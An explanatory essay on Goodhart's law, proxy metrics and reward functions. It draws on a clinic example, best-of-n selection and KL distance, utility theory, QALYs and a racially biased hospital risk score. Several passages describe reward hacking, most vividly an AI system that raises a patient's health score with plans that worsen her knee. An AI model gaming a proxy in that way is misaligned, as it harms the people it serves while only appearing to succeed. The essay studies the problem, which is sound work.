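# Giving a goal as a single number: health scores, proxy metrics and Goodhart's law

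## What does it mean to give a goal as a single number?

A scalar metric, or score, is a single number that people use to judge how well they are meeting a goal. Exam averages and hospital waiting times are examples. Scores appeal most when the goal is hard to put into words, because anyone can compare two numbers, track one over the years, or give one to someone else as an instruction. Increasingly, that someone else is an AI system. Almost all current methods for aligning language models with human wishes work by increasing a number, as Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025) note in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*. But a score can improve while the thing people wanted from it does not.

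Suppose a clinic wants to improve its patients' health and uses an AI system to write each patient a weekly plan of exercise, diet and medication. The clinic tells the system to raise the patient's "health score", which runs from 0 to 100 and combines daily step count, blood pressure and body weight. The score is a sensible choice because a watch, a cuff and a scale supply the data cheaply, and in the clinic's old records the patients with high scores were mostly the healthier ones. But when people talk about their health, they also mean their pain, their mood and whether they can manage without help, and the score includes none of these.

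One patient with a bad knee follows the system's plan and goes from 4,000 to 9,000 steps a day. Her score rises from 55 to 75, but her knee now hurts at night and her daughter does the shopping.

### The clinic's score and the clinic's goal

The true goal is what the clinic wants for this woman, whether or not anyone can write it down. The health score is a proxy, a measurable quantity that the clinic uses in place of the true goal. Pain, mood and independence are omitted features, which matter to the true goal but do not enter the score. The gap is the difference between how well the proxy is doing and how well the true goal is doing. Here the proxy has gained 20 points and her health has probably got worse, so the gap has widened. Nobody can say by how many points, because nobody has a number for her health. Researchers who want to measure a gap usually run an experiment in which they stipulate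 that a second number is the true goal.

The clinic can't close the gap between health and the score by defining health as the score. In Texarkana around 1970, contractors were paid to teach disadvantaged pupils, with a fee that depended on each pupil's gains on an achievement test. They taught the answers to items on the final test. Their defense, as the American psychologist Donald Campbell recounted it, was that the agreed goal was by definition a higher score on that one test. Most people thought this scandalous because they had wanted the children to learn, even though learning was not in the contract. The true goal in this sense is what the people who set the task want, even if a contract defines it as something else.

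A reward function is a rule that gives an AI system a number for each result during training. A programmer could write the clinic's rule in a few lines, with so many points per thousand steps and so many for a blood pressure in the normal range. For many tasks, such as giving helpful answers, nobody knows how to write the rule, so developers collect human ratings and train a second network to predict them. This network is called a reward model, and its predictions are used as the reward. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) studies reward models that predict which of two options a person will prefer. The clinic could train one on doctors' choices between pairs of plans.

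Such a model might well pick up some of what the formula leaves out, since doctors care about pain. It would still be a proxy at two removes, because the network approximates the doctors' preferences, which in turn approximate the patient's health. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law*, a short technical post, acknowledges that even human preferences can fail to capture what people really care about, then sets that problem aside to focus on the mathematics. Much of the technical literature does the same, so when an experiment reports a "true" reward, it is worth checking what was used as that reward.

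### Precise, valid, and under pressure

People often answer worries about a score by offering to measure it better, which can mean making the measure more precise or more valid. Precision is how little random error a measure has and how finely it separates cases. Validity is how well it tracks what it is supposed to measure. A scale whose readings agree to the gram but are always 3 kg too high is precise but not valid. If a second scale's readings scatter by about 3 kg around the correct weight, averaging nine of them cuts the scatter to about 1 kg, but averaging any number of readings from the first scale leaves its 3 kg error unchanged.

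Validity also depends on the use. The scale that reads 3 kg high is perfectly good for finding out whether a patient has *lost* weight, because the error cancels. And a step counter can be valid for steps without being valid for health. If the clinic buys watches that never miss a step, it will know the knee patient's step count exactly and know nothing more about her knee. (Extra precision can even make matters worse once somebody is maximizing the score.)

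Whether a score is good enough also depends on how people use it. If a nurse checks the scores once a month to decide whom to telephone, they describe patients who are living as they would have anyway, so the link between high scores and good health in the old records should still hold. The AI system, however, maximizes the score by choosing plans for their effect on it, so its patients are no longer like the patients in those records.

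Campbell noted that people in Chicago trusted the city's census but were suspicious of its vote counts, even though the vote counts had elaborate safeguards and the census had very few. He thought they were right. Votes decided who got jobs, money and power, so people had always had reason to tamper with them, whereas until recently hardly anyone had used the census to decide anything. He admitted that his evidence on these matters was mostly anecdotal.

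### Goodhart, Campbell and Strathern

The problem's usual name, Goodhart's law, comes from monetary policy. In the early 1970s central banks began to set targets for the money supply to help control inflation. There are several ways to measure a country's money supply, and each central bank tended to pick the one that had so far shown the steadiest relationship with national income in cash terms, and hence with inflation. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In *Goodhart’s law* (2018), the British economist Charles Goodhart accepts that the oil shock and the other upheavals of 1973–74 would have weakened them somewhat anyway, but he noticed that the breakdowns seemed worst for the measures the banks had chosen as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975 he remarked that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once somebody puts pressure on it to control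 something.

Goodhart meant his law as a "humorous, throwaway line", and says that it rested on limited observation and no deeper analysis. The evidence for it is weaker than the word "law" suggests. The steadiest of several past relationships looks steady partly by luck, so it would have become somewhat less steady later even if no bank had acted on the target.

Campbell's version, which he stated in various forms from 1969 on, concerns social statistics such as crime rates and test scores. The more people use such an indicator to make decisions, he wrote, the more pressure there will be to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it was meant to monitor. One of his examples came from Skolnick's 1966 study of American policing. Officials judged police departments by their clearance rate, the share of crimes solved. A burglar caught in the act could get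 a lighter sentence by confessing to unsolved burglaries, perhaps including some he hadn't committed, which improved the clearance rate but made the outcome less just.

The popular wording, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure," came later, in Marilyn Strathern's *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), an anthropologist's paper on the spread of auditing in British universities. Strathern was passing on a formulation by Keith Hoskin, who had credited Goodhart, and many people now misattribute the sentence to Goodhart.

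The three claims differ, as the clinic example shows. Goodhart predicts that the link between score and health in the old records will weaken once the clinic uses the score to guide its decisions. This doesn't imply that staff will cheat or that patients will end up worse off. Campbell predicts that staff will start to distort the records and that they will change the care itself to raise the score. The second is a claim of harm. Strathern claims only that the score will stop being a reliable guide to who is healthy, but she states this without qualification, whereas Goodhart wrote "tend to" and Campbell described a matter of degree. Taken literally, her claim is too strong, as the next few paragraphs will show. People now use "Goodhart's law" for all of these claims, but the defensible core is only that a measure tends to lose its link to the goal once people use it as a target.

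### Best-of-n, and how to measure a push

All of these versions involve optimization pressure, which is how hard someone searches or changes the options to raise the score. Best-of-n is the simplest way to apply it to an AI system and the easiest to analyze. The system draws n candidate answers, scores each with the proxy, and returns the one with the highest score. In the clinic, the system might draft 100 plans for the woman with the bad knee, predict the health score each would lead to, and give her the plan with the highest prediction.

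Selection alone can greatly change which plan she gets, without any training or cheating, even though each of the 100 drafts is one the system might have written anyway. Suppose that one draft in a hundred tells her to walk through the pain, and that such plans get the highest predicted scores. With a single draft, she has a 1% chance of getting such a plan. With 100 drafts, she gets one whenever at least one appears, and the chance of that is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

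Best-of-n can still be useful. The OpenAI researchers report that in WebGPT, a system that browsed the web to answer questions, people liked the results significantly more when the system kept the best of only four answers, as scored by the reward model. The score was still a useful measure after it became a target, which contradicts a literal reading of Strathern's sentence.

To compare a light push with a heavy one, researchers use the KL distance (short for Kullback–Leibler), a measure of how far a system's behavior has moved from its starting behavior. Take an answer from the new system, and work out how many times likelier it is under the new system than under the old one. Take the logarithm of that ratio, and average over the answers that the new system gives. If nothing has changed, every ratio is 1 and the distance is zero. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat. (Strictly it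 isn't a distance, since measuring from old to new gives a different figure from measuring from new to old.)

For best-of-n there is a short formula:

KL = log n − (n − 1)/n

We can derive the formula by ranking all the plans the system could write by score and giving each a position u between 0 (worst) and 1 (best). Ordinary drafts are spread evenly over this range, so their density is 1 everywhere. The best of n drafts lies below u only if all n do, which has probability u^n, so its density at u is n·u^(n−1). Because the old density is 1, this is also the ratio of new to old likelihood. Its logarithm is log n + (n − 1)·log u. For the best draft, log u averages −1/n, so the log ratio averages log n − (n − 1)/n.

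With n = 100, log n is 4.605 and (n − 1)/n is 0.99, so the difference is about 3.6 nats. A clinic that discarded drafts until one landed in the top 1% would have moved log 100, or 4.6 nats. Best-of-100 moves a little less because in 37% of cases none of the hundred drafts is in the top 1%.

The distance grows slowly, by roughly 2.3 nats for each tenfold increase in n. Gao and colleagues reached about 6 nats with n = 1,000 and needed n = 60,000 to reach about 10. To optimize harder, developers use reinforcement learning, which repeatedly adjusts the system itself toward whatever earned a high reward.

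The formula behind these figures gives only an upper limit, though many earlier papers treated it as exact. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) corrected this with the counterexample of a system that can give only two answers, each half the time. However large n is, selection can at most make the system always give the better-scoring answer, a move of log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 3.6 nats at n = 100 and keeps rising as n grows. It is close to the true value when the system is unlikely to draw the same answer twice, as with long pieces of text.

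The other caution is that KL distance measures all movement, including movement unrelated to the score. A system that began writing all its plans in rhyme would move a long way without affecting anybody's steps. Gao and colleagues found that reinforcement learning moves much further in KL distance than best-of-n for the same improvement, and they advise against using KL distance to compare different methods. Within a single method, it works well for controlling how much the score is optimized.

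### Solved problems and mathematical understanding

The same distinction between proxy and goal underlies a dispute among mathematicians about a proxy with a very good record. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, as Howlett (2026) reported in *25 winners of math’s ‘Nobel Prize’ decry the AI invasion*. Three days later, in *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*, Terence Tao and 24 other winners of the Fields Medal (2026) objected to AI companies' use of famous open problems as a benchmark. The medalists accept that AI can now solve major problems, but they object that solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight.

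The signatories also explain why the proxy used to work. To solve a famous problem, a mathematician had to find new ideas, and other mathematicians then spent years discussing and simplifying the solution, ideally until a student could read it in a textbook. A solved problem was therefore a reliable sign that understanding had grown or soon would. When an AI system produces the solution and a company rushes to announce it, the signatories say, there is no time to write it up properly, isolate the new method or credit earlier work. These are omitted features in the clinic's sense. The count of solved problems doesn't include them, and for a long time it didn't have to, because they followed from solving the problem anyway. The measure has this gap even though it is precise, since a problem is either solved or not, and few fields have a sharper measure of success.

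Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician and AI researcher at Google DeepMind, agrees in Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026) that the true value of mathematics lies in understanding. But he argues that what counts as understanding, or even as a valid proof, has changed before, with symbolic calculation and then with computer-assisted proofs. The classification of finite simple groups already runs to thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He writes that it may take many mathematicians working together to interpret what an AI system produces, and he doesn't think that is necessarily a fault.

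The medalists' warning that mass-produced answers could ruin "fertile ground" is a forecast, and neither they nor Nguyen offers a measurement of understanding. Both sides agree that solving problems is a proxy for understanding, but they can't settle how good a proxy it is, partly because they disagree about what counts as understanding.

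## Can every goal be written as one number to maximize?

The clinic's health score left out pain, mood and independence, so raising it could leave the woman with the bad knee worse off. Perhaps the clinic picked the wrong number, and a better one exists that goes up exactly when her life gets better. Most of the theorems are about whether such a number exists. Whether anyone can write it down is a separate question, but people often take an answer to one as an answer to both.

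### What von Neumann and Morgenstern proved

The standard result comes from the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who worked it out in the 1940s. They started from preferences and derived the numbers afterwards. Suppose the woman is considering knee surgery, which will either let her walk without pain or fail and leave her unable to walk. If she declines, she keeps her sore knee. Ask her to compare these outcomes, and also gambles over them, such as an operation with an 80% chance of success. Her preferences have to meet four conditions, or axioms:

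- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one or is exactly indifferent. She never answers that she can't compare them.
- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, then she likes A at least as much as C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a coin flip between A and C to a coin flip between B and C, whatever C is and however biased the coin.
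- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as getting B for certain.

If her preferences meet all four axioms, there is a utility function that gives each outcome a number such that she prefers one gamble to another exactly when its average utility is higher. Conversely, anyone who always maximizes average utility meets the axioms.

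To get the numbers, we assign walking without pain a utility of 100 and being unable to walk a utility of 0, then ask her what chance of success would make her indifferent between having the operation and keeping her sore knee. If she says 80%, the sore knee gets a utility of 80. An operation that succeeds 90% of the time has an average utility of 90, so she should have it, and she should refuse one that succeeds 70% of the time. We can assign a number to any other outcome by asking similar questions.

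Unlike the clinic's score, this number reflects everything that affects the patient's choices, including pain if she takes it into account. But the scale is arbitrary. We could have used 32 and 212 instead of 0 and 100, just as Fahrenheit and Celsius describe the same temperatures. Abel and Ho (2026), in *The syntax and semantics of goals*, argue that a reward of "7" means nothing apart from the preferences it stands for. The theorem turns preferences into a number, so a clinic can't use it without first knowing what its patient prefers.

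Real people also break the axioms. The economist Maurice Allais devised a puzzle in which people choose between $1 million for certain and a gamble with a 10% chance of $5 million, an 89% chance of $1 million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many take the certain million. When the choice is between an 11% chance of $1 million and a 10% chance of $5 million, many of the same people choose the chance at $5 million. No utility function fits both choices. If we set the utility of nothing at zero, preferring the certain million implies that 0.11 times the utility of $1 million exceeds 0.10 times the utility of $5 million, and the other choice implies the opposite.

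*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) answers this kind of evidence by separating a goal from the behavior of someone pursuing it, since a person can have a coherent goal and pursue it badly. That seems right when people slip or get confused, but it is less convincing when they hear the inconsistency explained and stand by both choices.

### From utility to reward

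A reinforcement learning system usually gets a reward at each step, rather than one number for its whole life, and learns to increase the total. In 2004 Richard Sutton, one of the founders of the field, proposed that "all of what we mean by goals and purposes" can be thought of as maximizing the expected sum of these rewards. This is called the reward hypothesis, and much of the field takes it for granted.

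The four axioms already yield a version of it. Let each day's reward be that day's change in utility. If the woman's history so far has a utility of 60 and today raises it to 62, today's reward is 2. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history. But Bowling and colleagues point out that calculating today's reward may require a complete memory of everything that came before. In practice, developers mostly use a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

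A reward of this kind cannot express some very simple goals. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) describe an agent on a grid that must always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is. If the reward depends only on the agent's square and its move, no choice of rewards makes the four acceptable behaviors score higher than all the others. Their second example is a task with two situations and two actions, in which the agent must use each action in exactly one situation.

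A prescription can have the same structure. Suppose the woman must take exactly one pill a day, at breakfast or at dinner, because two are an overdose and none leaves her untreated. Let b be the extra reward for taking a pill at breakfast rather than skipping it, and d the same for dinner. Taking both pills then earns her b + d more than taking none. For one pill at either time to beat none, b and d must both be positive. But then b + d is larger than either b or d, so the overdose earns the highest reward.

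The repair is easy here. If the system records whether she has already had today's pill, the rule can reward the dinner pill only when she skipped the one at breakfast. So the failure lies in what information the reward depends on, and a designer who notices it can often fix it by adding to the record. Abel and colleagues also checked whether such failures arise only in contrived cases. They drew random tasks in tiny environments, 200 at a time, typically with four situations and three actions, and tested whether any Markov reward could express each one. In nearly every setting some tasks failed, and more failed when the acceptable behaviors were less alike. (A random task is not much like a goal that somebody has, so these rates don't carry over to real ones.)

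Bowling and colleagues found the exact condition. They add a fifth axiom, which they call temporal γ-indifference. Take two prospects, A and B, and put the same step t in front of both. The axiom requires that this multiplies the strength of the preference between them by a factor γ(t), which lies between 0 and 1 and doesn't depend on what A and B are. In terms of utilities:

u(t, then A) − u(t, then B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

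Now let B be the empty prospect, in which nothing more happens, and set its utility to zero. Write r(t) for the utility of the step t alone. The equation becomes:

u(t, then A) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(A)

This is the usual formula of reinforcement learning, which adds the reward now to the discounted value of whatever follows. Bowling and colleagues proved that preferences have a Markov reward of this form if and only if they satisfy all five axioms, and they provide a version of the proof in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The preferences in the pill example violate the fifth axiom. Skipping the pill at dinner should be better than taking it if the person took one at breakfast, and worse if they didn't. But the discount factor can't be negative, so what happened at breakfast can weaken or remove the preference at dinner but can't reverse it.

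The reward hypothesis therefore holds for goals that meet five conditions (with some assumptions about what counts as a goal) and fails for the rest, including some ordinary ones. Bowling and colleagues show that goals with a limit attached can violate independence. Suppose the clinic wants the largest gain in fitness that keeps the risk of injury at 10% or less. Plan A gains 5 points with no risk, and plan B gains 10 points with a 15% risk, so the clinic has to choose A. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the patient gets her plan or stays at home, with no gain and no risk. Plan A now has an average gain of 2.5 points. Plan B has an average gain of 5 points and a 7.5% risk, which is within the limit, so the clinic prefers B. This violates independence because adding the same coin flip to both plans should not change which one the clinic prefers.

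A defender of the axioms can reply that the limit is a crude way of giving injuries a weight, and that a clinic that knew the right weight wouldn't need the limit. That may be right, but medical guidelines and safety laws contain many limits, and the people who wrote them may have meant them as strict limits, not as rough weights.

### The dispute over "Reward is enough"

*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021), which Sutton co-wrote, goes further than his reward hypothesis. It suggests that intelligence and all the abilities that go with it can be understood as serving the maximization of reward. The paper distinguishes this proposal, which is about the abilities a system would acquire in pursuing almost any reward, from the reward hypothesis, which is about the goals a reward can express. In the paper's example, a system that gets +1 for each round pebble it collects might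 have to learn about tides, persuade people to help, invent machinery and found a corporation to collect as many as possible.

If "Reward is enough" is right, almost any reward could produce intelligence, but that doesn't help a clinic that wants to achieve a particular goal. The paper says little about which goals a reward can express, beyond the claim that a single number can represent weighted combinations of objectives, trade-offs over time and different attitudes to risk.

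*Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021) objects to both parts. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximizer, a thought experiment in which a superintelligent system told to make paperclips uses up all available resources doing so. They also deny that weighted combinations can do what people need. Suppose the clinic rates three plans for fitness and comfort. One gets 10 and 0, another gets 0 and 10, and a balanced plan gets 4 and 4. With a weight of w on fitness and 1 − w on comfort, the plans score 10w, 10(1 − w) and 4. Whatever w is, one of the first two scores at least 5, so a weighted sum never picks the balanced plan, even if every patient would choose it.

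This is a good objection to weighted sums, but it doesn't apply to some other single numbers. The clinic could score each plan by the lower of its two ratings, and the balanced plan would win, 4 to 0. The objection is stronger in reinforcement learning, because the lower of two running totals can't be split into a reward for each step unless the system keeps track of both totals.

Another of their examples defeats every single number. Suppose that safety has absolute priority over comfort, so that comfort only breaks ties, in the way that the second letter of a word matters in a dictionary only when the first letters match. If both vary continuously, no function can give this ranking. Each level of safety would need its own stretch of the number line, running from low comfort to high, and no two stretches could overlap. Every stretch contains a fraction, so there would have to be at least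 as many fractions as levels of safety, and there are not. (Georg Cantor proved in the 19th century that a line has more points than there are fractions.)

Whole-number ratings remove the difficulty only when outcomes are certain. If comfort runs from 0 to 99, the score 100 × safety + comfort puts the plans in dictionary order. But a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing a point of safety lowers the expected score by only 0.1, so under this score the patient should accept that risk for one extra point of comfort, which absolute priority forbids. Absolute priority violates the continuity axiom. How much this matters depends on how many people have such a goal, which would rule out even crossing a road to buy an ice cream.

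Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. They accept that evolution selects for reproductive success, but note that it has produced animals with many separate drives. Pain needs a response at once, for example, while hunger can wait for hours or days. They take this as evidence against a single reward. It is good evidence about how animals work, but shifting priorities don't rule out describing them with a single number, because a utility function can rate food higher for a hungry animal than for a full one.

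Using several numbers lets a designer express more goals. According to *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023), for any set of acceptable behaviors that involve no randomness, there is a set of reward numbers that picks it out. The system must still choose one action, though, so somebody has to decide how to trade the numbers off.

### Goods that people can't compare

Completeness, the axiom that every pair of outcomes can be ranked, may be the hardest axiom to defend, although it looks the most harmless. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) give doubts about completeness as a main reason for their field to stop taking the reward hypothesis for granted. Some values, such as happiness and justice, may not be comparable at all, and even a walk on the beach and a breakfast may have no common measure. They quote the philosopher Ruth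 Chang, who observes that a stick can only be greater than a billiard ball "in some respect", such as length or mass.

The axiom allows for indifference, but a person who can't choose between two things isn't necessarily indifferent between them. Philosophers test for indifference by slightly improving one of the options. Suppose the woman can take a strong painkiller that lets her walk but clouds her thinking, or do without it and keep a clear head and a sore knee, and she has no preference. If the two options were exactly equal for her, she would choose the painkiller once it let her walk another fifty meters. If she still couldn't choose, as many people in her position couldn't, then she was never indifferent, and she has no ranking for a utility function to represent.

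A theory of choice can do without completeness, the assumption that a person can compare any two options. The mathematician Robert Aumann showed in 1962 that there can still be a utility function that gives a higher number to whichever option she prefers. But a higher number no longer always means that she prefers an option, because the function also ranks options she can't compare, and nothing in her preferences explains why one of them ranks higher. A system that maximizes this number will treat those arbitrary rankings as her preferences.

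*The Specification Trap* (2025) makes a stronger claim, based on the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that liberty, equality, mercy and other basic values often have no common measure. It concludes that, if Berlin is right, no consistent utility function can completely represent human values. That doesn't follow, because people can often rank two options without a unit for comparing them, and the theorem needs only the rankings. If the rankings cover every gamble and meet the other axioms, a common unit can be derived from them. The theorem would not apply if people had no ranking for some options, or refused to trade one value for any amount of another. There may well be many such cases, but the lack of a common measure doesn't establish them.

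*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* (2025) argues that completeness fails for evolved creatures because organisms in different niches, such as grass and grasshoppers, have no ranking relative to each other. But a single grasshopper could still have complete preferences, even if evolution doesn't rank species.

Reward models trained on human ratings have complete preferences because raters must pick one of two answers and can't mark them as incomparable. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) calls the procedure flawed from the start for this reason, but the damage is probably more limited. If raters can't compare two kinds of answer, their picks should split about evenly, and the model will learn to give both kinds about the same score. It then treats them as tied, so the slightest improvement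 to one makes the model prefer it, whereas a slight improvement didn't settle the choice in the painkiller example. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026) criticizes developers more broadly for using preferences in place of values and then treating those preferences as shared by everyone and unchanging.

### The QALY, a single number for health

Health economists have had to express health as a single number, the quality-adjusted life year (QALY). A year in full health counts as 1 and death counts as 0. A year in worse health counts as a number between 0 and 1, or below 0 if people consider the condition worse than death.

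The weights are based on answers from patients and, usually, the general public. Patients fill in a questionnaire, most often the EQ-5D, which asks about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain or discomfort, and anxiety or depression, the things that the clinic's score left out. Their answers place them in one of a fixed list of health states (243 in the older version). To find out how bad each state is, researchers usually ask members of the public. In a time trade-off interview, they ask someone to imagine living in a given state for ten years and then dying, and to say how many years in full health would be just as good. If the answer is seven, this person would give up three years of life to be free of the condition, and the weight is 7/10, or 0.7. For the original British weights, researchers interviewed about 3,000 people on some 40 of the states and estimated the weights for the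 rest statistically.

Ten years at a weight of 0.7 count as 10 × 0.7 = 7 QALYs, the same as seven years in full health. If knee surgery would raise the weight to 0.9 for those ten years, it would add 2 QALYs. If the surgery costs an extra £12,000, it costs £6,000 per QALY gained, which a health service can compare with the cost per QALY of a cancer drug.

This product is a utility in von Neumann and Morgenstern's sense only if people's preferences meet certain conditions, which *Utility Functions for Life Years and Health Status* (Pliskin, Shepard and Weinstein, 1980) derives for the simple case of a constant state of health followed by death. A person's attitude to gambles about length of life must not depend on her state of health, and her attitude to gambles about health must not depend on how long she will live. She must also be willing to give up the same share of her remaining life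 for full health however long she has left. If she would give up three years out of ten, she must be willing to give up six out of twenty, and nearly four months if she has only one year left. Finally, she must be neutral about risk in length of life, so that a coin flip between 5 and 15 healthy years is as good to her as 10 for certain.

Many people would take the ten years. Pliskin and colleagues allow for this with a more general formula, utility = (weight × years)^r, where r is below 1 for people who dislike risk. With r = ½, ten healthy years have a utility of √10, about 3.16, while the coin flip averages about 3.05. A time trade-off interview can't measure r, because it sets (weight × 10)^r equal to 7^r, which gives a weight of 0.7 whatever r is. So two people can give the same answers in the interview but want different operations.

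Adding up QALYs across patients requires another assumption, which doesn't follow from the utility theorem. Each person's utility scale is arbitrary, so a one-point gain for one person can't be compared with a one-point gain for another. QALYs use a common scale by stipulating that death is 0 and full health is 1 for everyone.

In the 1980s, the British philosopher John Harris objected that maximizing QALYs disadvantages disabled people. Suppose that two people each need a treatment that would give them ten more years, and one of them has a permanent disability with a weight of 0.7. Saving her yields 7 QALYs and saving the other yields 10, so a health service that maximizes QALYs will give the other person priority, although her life presumably matters as much to her. The objection is stronger when the weights come from members of the public who are only imagining a condition, because people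 who live with it often rate their lives higher.

Defenders reply that the same weights help disabled people when a treatment would relieve the disability, because patients with a low weight have more to gain. They also point out that health services generally use QALYs to compare treatments for groups of patients, not to rank individuals. Both replies are sound, but neither addresses people whose disability is permanent and who need a drug to stay alive. A rival measure, the equal value of life years gained, deals with their case by counting every added year the same, whatever the patient's health. But if two drugs each add five years, and patients on one spend those years in much better health, this measure gives both drugs the same credit for the added years.

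Governments differ on whether to use the quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to judge treatments. In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE), which decides which treatments the health service should fund, still relies on it. For about two decades NICE generally accepted treatments that cost up to £20,000 to £30,000 per QALY. In December 2025, after an agreement on medicines between Britain and the United States, it announced a rise to £25,000 to £35,000. Its committees also consider factors the QALY leaves out, and since 2022 they have been able to count a QALY as up to 1.7 for patients with the most severe conditions, so NICE doesn't simply maximize total QALYs.

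US law restricts the use of QALYs. The Affordable Care Act of 2010 bars Medicare, the federal insurance program for older and disabled people, from using cost per QALY, or any similar measure that discounts a life because of disability, as a threshold for coverage or payment. The Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which lets Medicare negotiate some drug prices, forbids it to use research in a way that treats extending the life of an elderly, disabled or terminally ill person as worth less. A 2024 federal rule bars hospitals and other organizations that receive federal health funding from denying or limiting treatment based on a measure that discounts a life because of disability. These laws don't ban QALYs in research, and private analysts in the United States still publish them.

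### From existence to a formula

Economists created the QALY by deciding which questions to ask, whose answers to use and what to do when the assumptions fail, not by deriving it from a theorem. Different decisions would have produced a different number.

Bowling and colleagues give a procedure for turning preferences into a reward function, but it requires the designer to know a lot already. It sorts possible experiences from worst to best by asking for comparisons, then finds a break-even gamble for each one, as we did with the sore knee. This is computationally efficient, but it still requires many answers. A small system that distinguishes 1,000 observations and 10 actions has 10,000 kinds of step. The procedure sorts each kind of step, taken once and taken twice in a row, which makes 20,000 items and about a quarter of a million comparisons, before finding any break-even points. Every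 answer has to be consistent with all the others. No patient could answer that many questions, and if she could, the clinic would know her goal without the number.

The designer would also need to know where the system will work. Abel and colleagues proved that even if she can write a reward function that expresses her goal for each of several environments, there may be no single function that expresses it in all of them. A reward function that suits patients who live alone might fail for patients who live with family, and there may be none that suits both.

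In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025), two of the people most closely associated with reward maximization, concede that one fixed reward doesn't seem to suit a general-purpose system that people can steer. They propose learning the reward instead, and sketch a neural network that would derive it from a user's request. If a user asked to "improve my fitness", the network might combine heart rate, sleep and steps, then adjust the mixture when she reported how satisfied she was. That would help the woman with the bad knee if she complained early enough. But they present no experiment to support the idea, and the system would ultimately be maximizing her reported satisfaction, which is another proxy.

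Vamplew and colleagues give the example of a squirrel. It may be possible to describe everything a squirrel does as maximizing a single reward called "survival", but an engineer who wants to build a machine that behaves like a squirrel still has to work out how much reward to give for burying a nut. The clinic has the same problem with its patient. If her preferences meet the five axioms, a reward function for them exists, but the clinic can't use the theorem to work out how many points to take off for a knee that hurts at night.

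## What do real health scores measure, and what do they miss?

Hospitals and AI companies have built health scores from things they could count, without a theorem for how much weight each health problem should get. Researchers have examined two of these scores closely. One is an American risk score that hospitals used to decide which patients needed extra care, and the other is HealthBench, which grades the health advice that AI systems give. Both leave out things that matter, even when nobody is trying to raise the scores.

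### A score for health needs that predicted costs

Many American hospitals run programs that give patients with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. Places are expensive, so hospitals use software to decide who should get one. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines the scores that one widely used product gave to 6,079 Black and 43,539 white primary care patients at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The researchers also had medical records and insurance claims, so they could compare each score with the patient's actual health and costs in the year it covered. Outsiders can rarely make this comparison because companies usually keep such software secret.

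The software used the previous year's insurance claims, including diagnoses, prescriptions and costs, but not the patient's race. The hospital automatically put anyone who scored above the 97th percentile forward for the program, and it asked doctors to consider the program for their patients above the 55th.

At the 97th percentile of the risk score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 chronic illnesses and white patients had 3.8. Blood tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern, so the difference didn't come only from how doctors had recorded diagnoses. Obermeyer and colleagues then simulated replacing healthier white patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The share of Black patients among those the hospital would automatically put forward rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

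The cause was the choice of target. The software predicted each patient's medical costs for the coming year, and hospitals used the prediction as a measure of health needs. Cost is a sensible proxy on average, since sicker people usually need more treatment. But care for Black patients cost $1,801 a year less than care for white patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including poverty, trouble getting to a clinic, distrust of doctors and discrimination by them. Whatever the reason, going without needed care lowered a patient's score.

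The software accurately predicted its target, cost, for both groups. At the median score, Black patients later cost $5,147 and white patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores, the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Checking the predictions against the bills would have revealed almost nothing wrong. Better predictions wouldn't have helped, because a perfect forecast of costs would have reproduced the $1,801 difference exactly. In the terms used for the bathroom scales, the score was precise but not valid for the way hospitals used it.

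*Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research*, a 2026 paper on how researchers choose what their data stand for, goes further and argues that the score would also have passed a conventional test of validity, though that depends on the test. A single correlation across all patients would have looked fine, because costs and illness are closely related. But comparing how ill the two groups are at the same score is also an ordinary test of validity, and that comparison exposed the problem.

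### Predicting illness instead

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new predictors on the hospital's data. They used the same method for each, excluded race as an input, and changed only what each one predicted. The table shows who and what ended up in the top 3% of scores.

| What the software predicted | Black patients in the top group | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic illnesses |
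|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 14.1% | 16.5% | 10.5% |
| Avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 21.0% | 14.2% | 13.0% |
| Active chronic illnesses | 26.7% | 12.1% | 14.8% |

Predicting illness nearly doubled the share of Black patients in the top group, to 26.7%, while that group's share of costs fell by about four percentage points. The share was 46.5% in the simulation, but it used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which no software can know in advance, so 26.7% is the more realistic figure for a hospital that wants to change its software.

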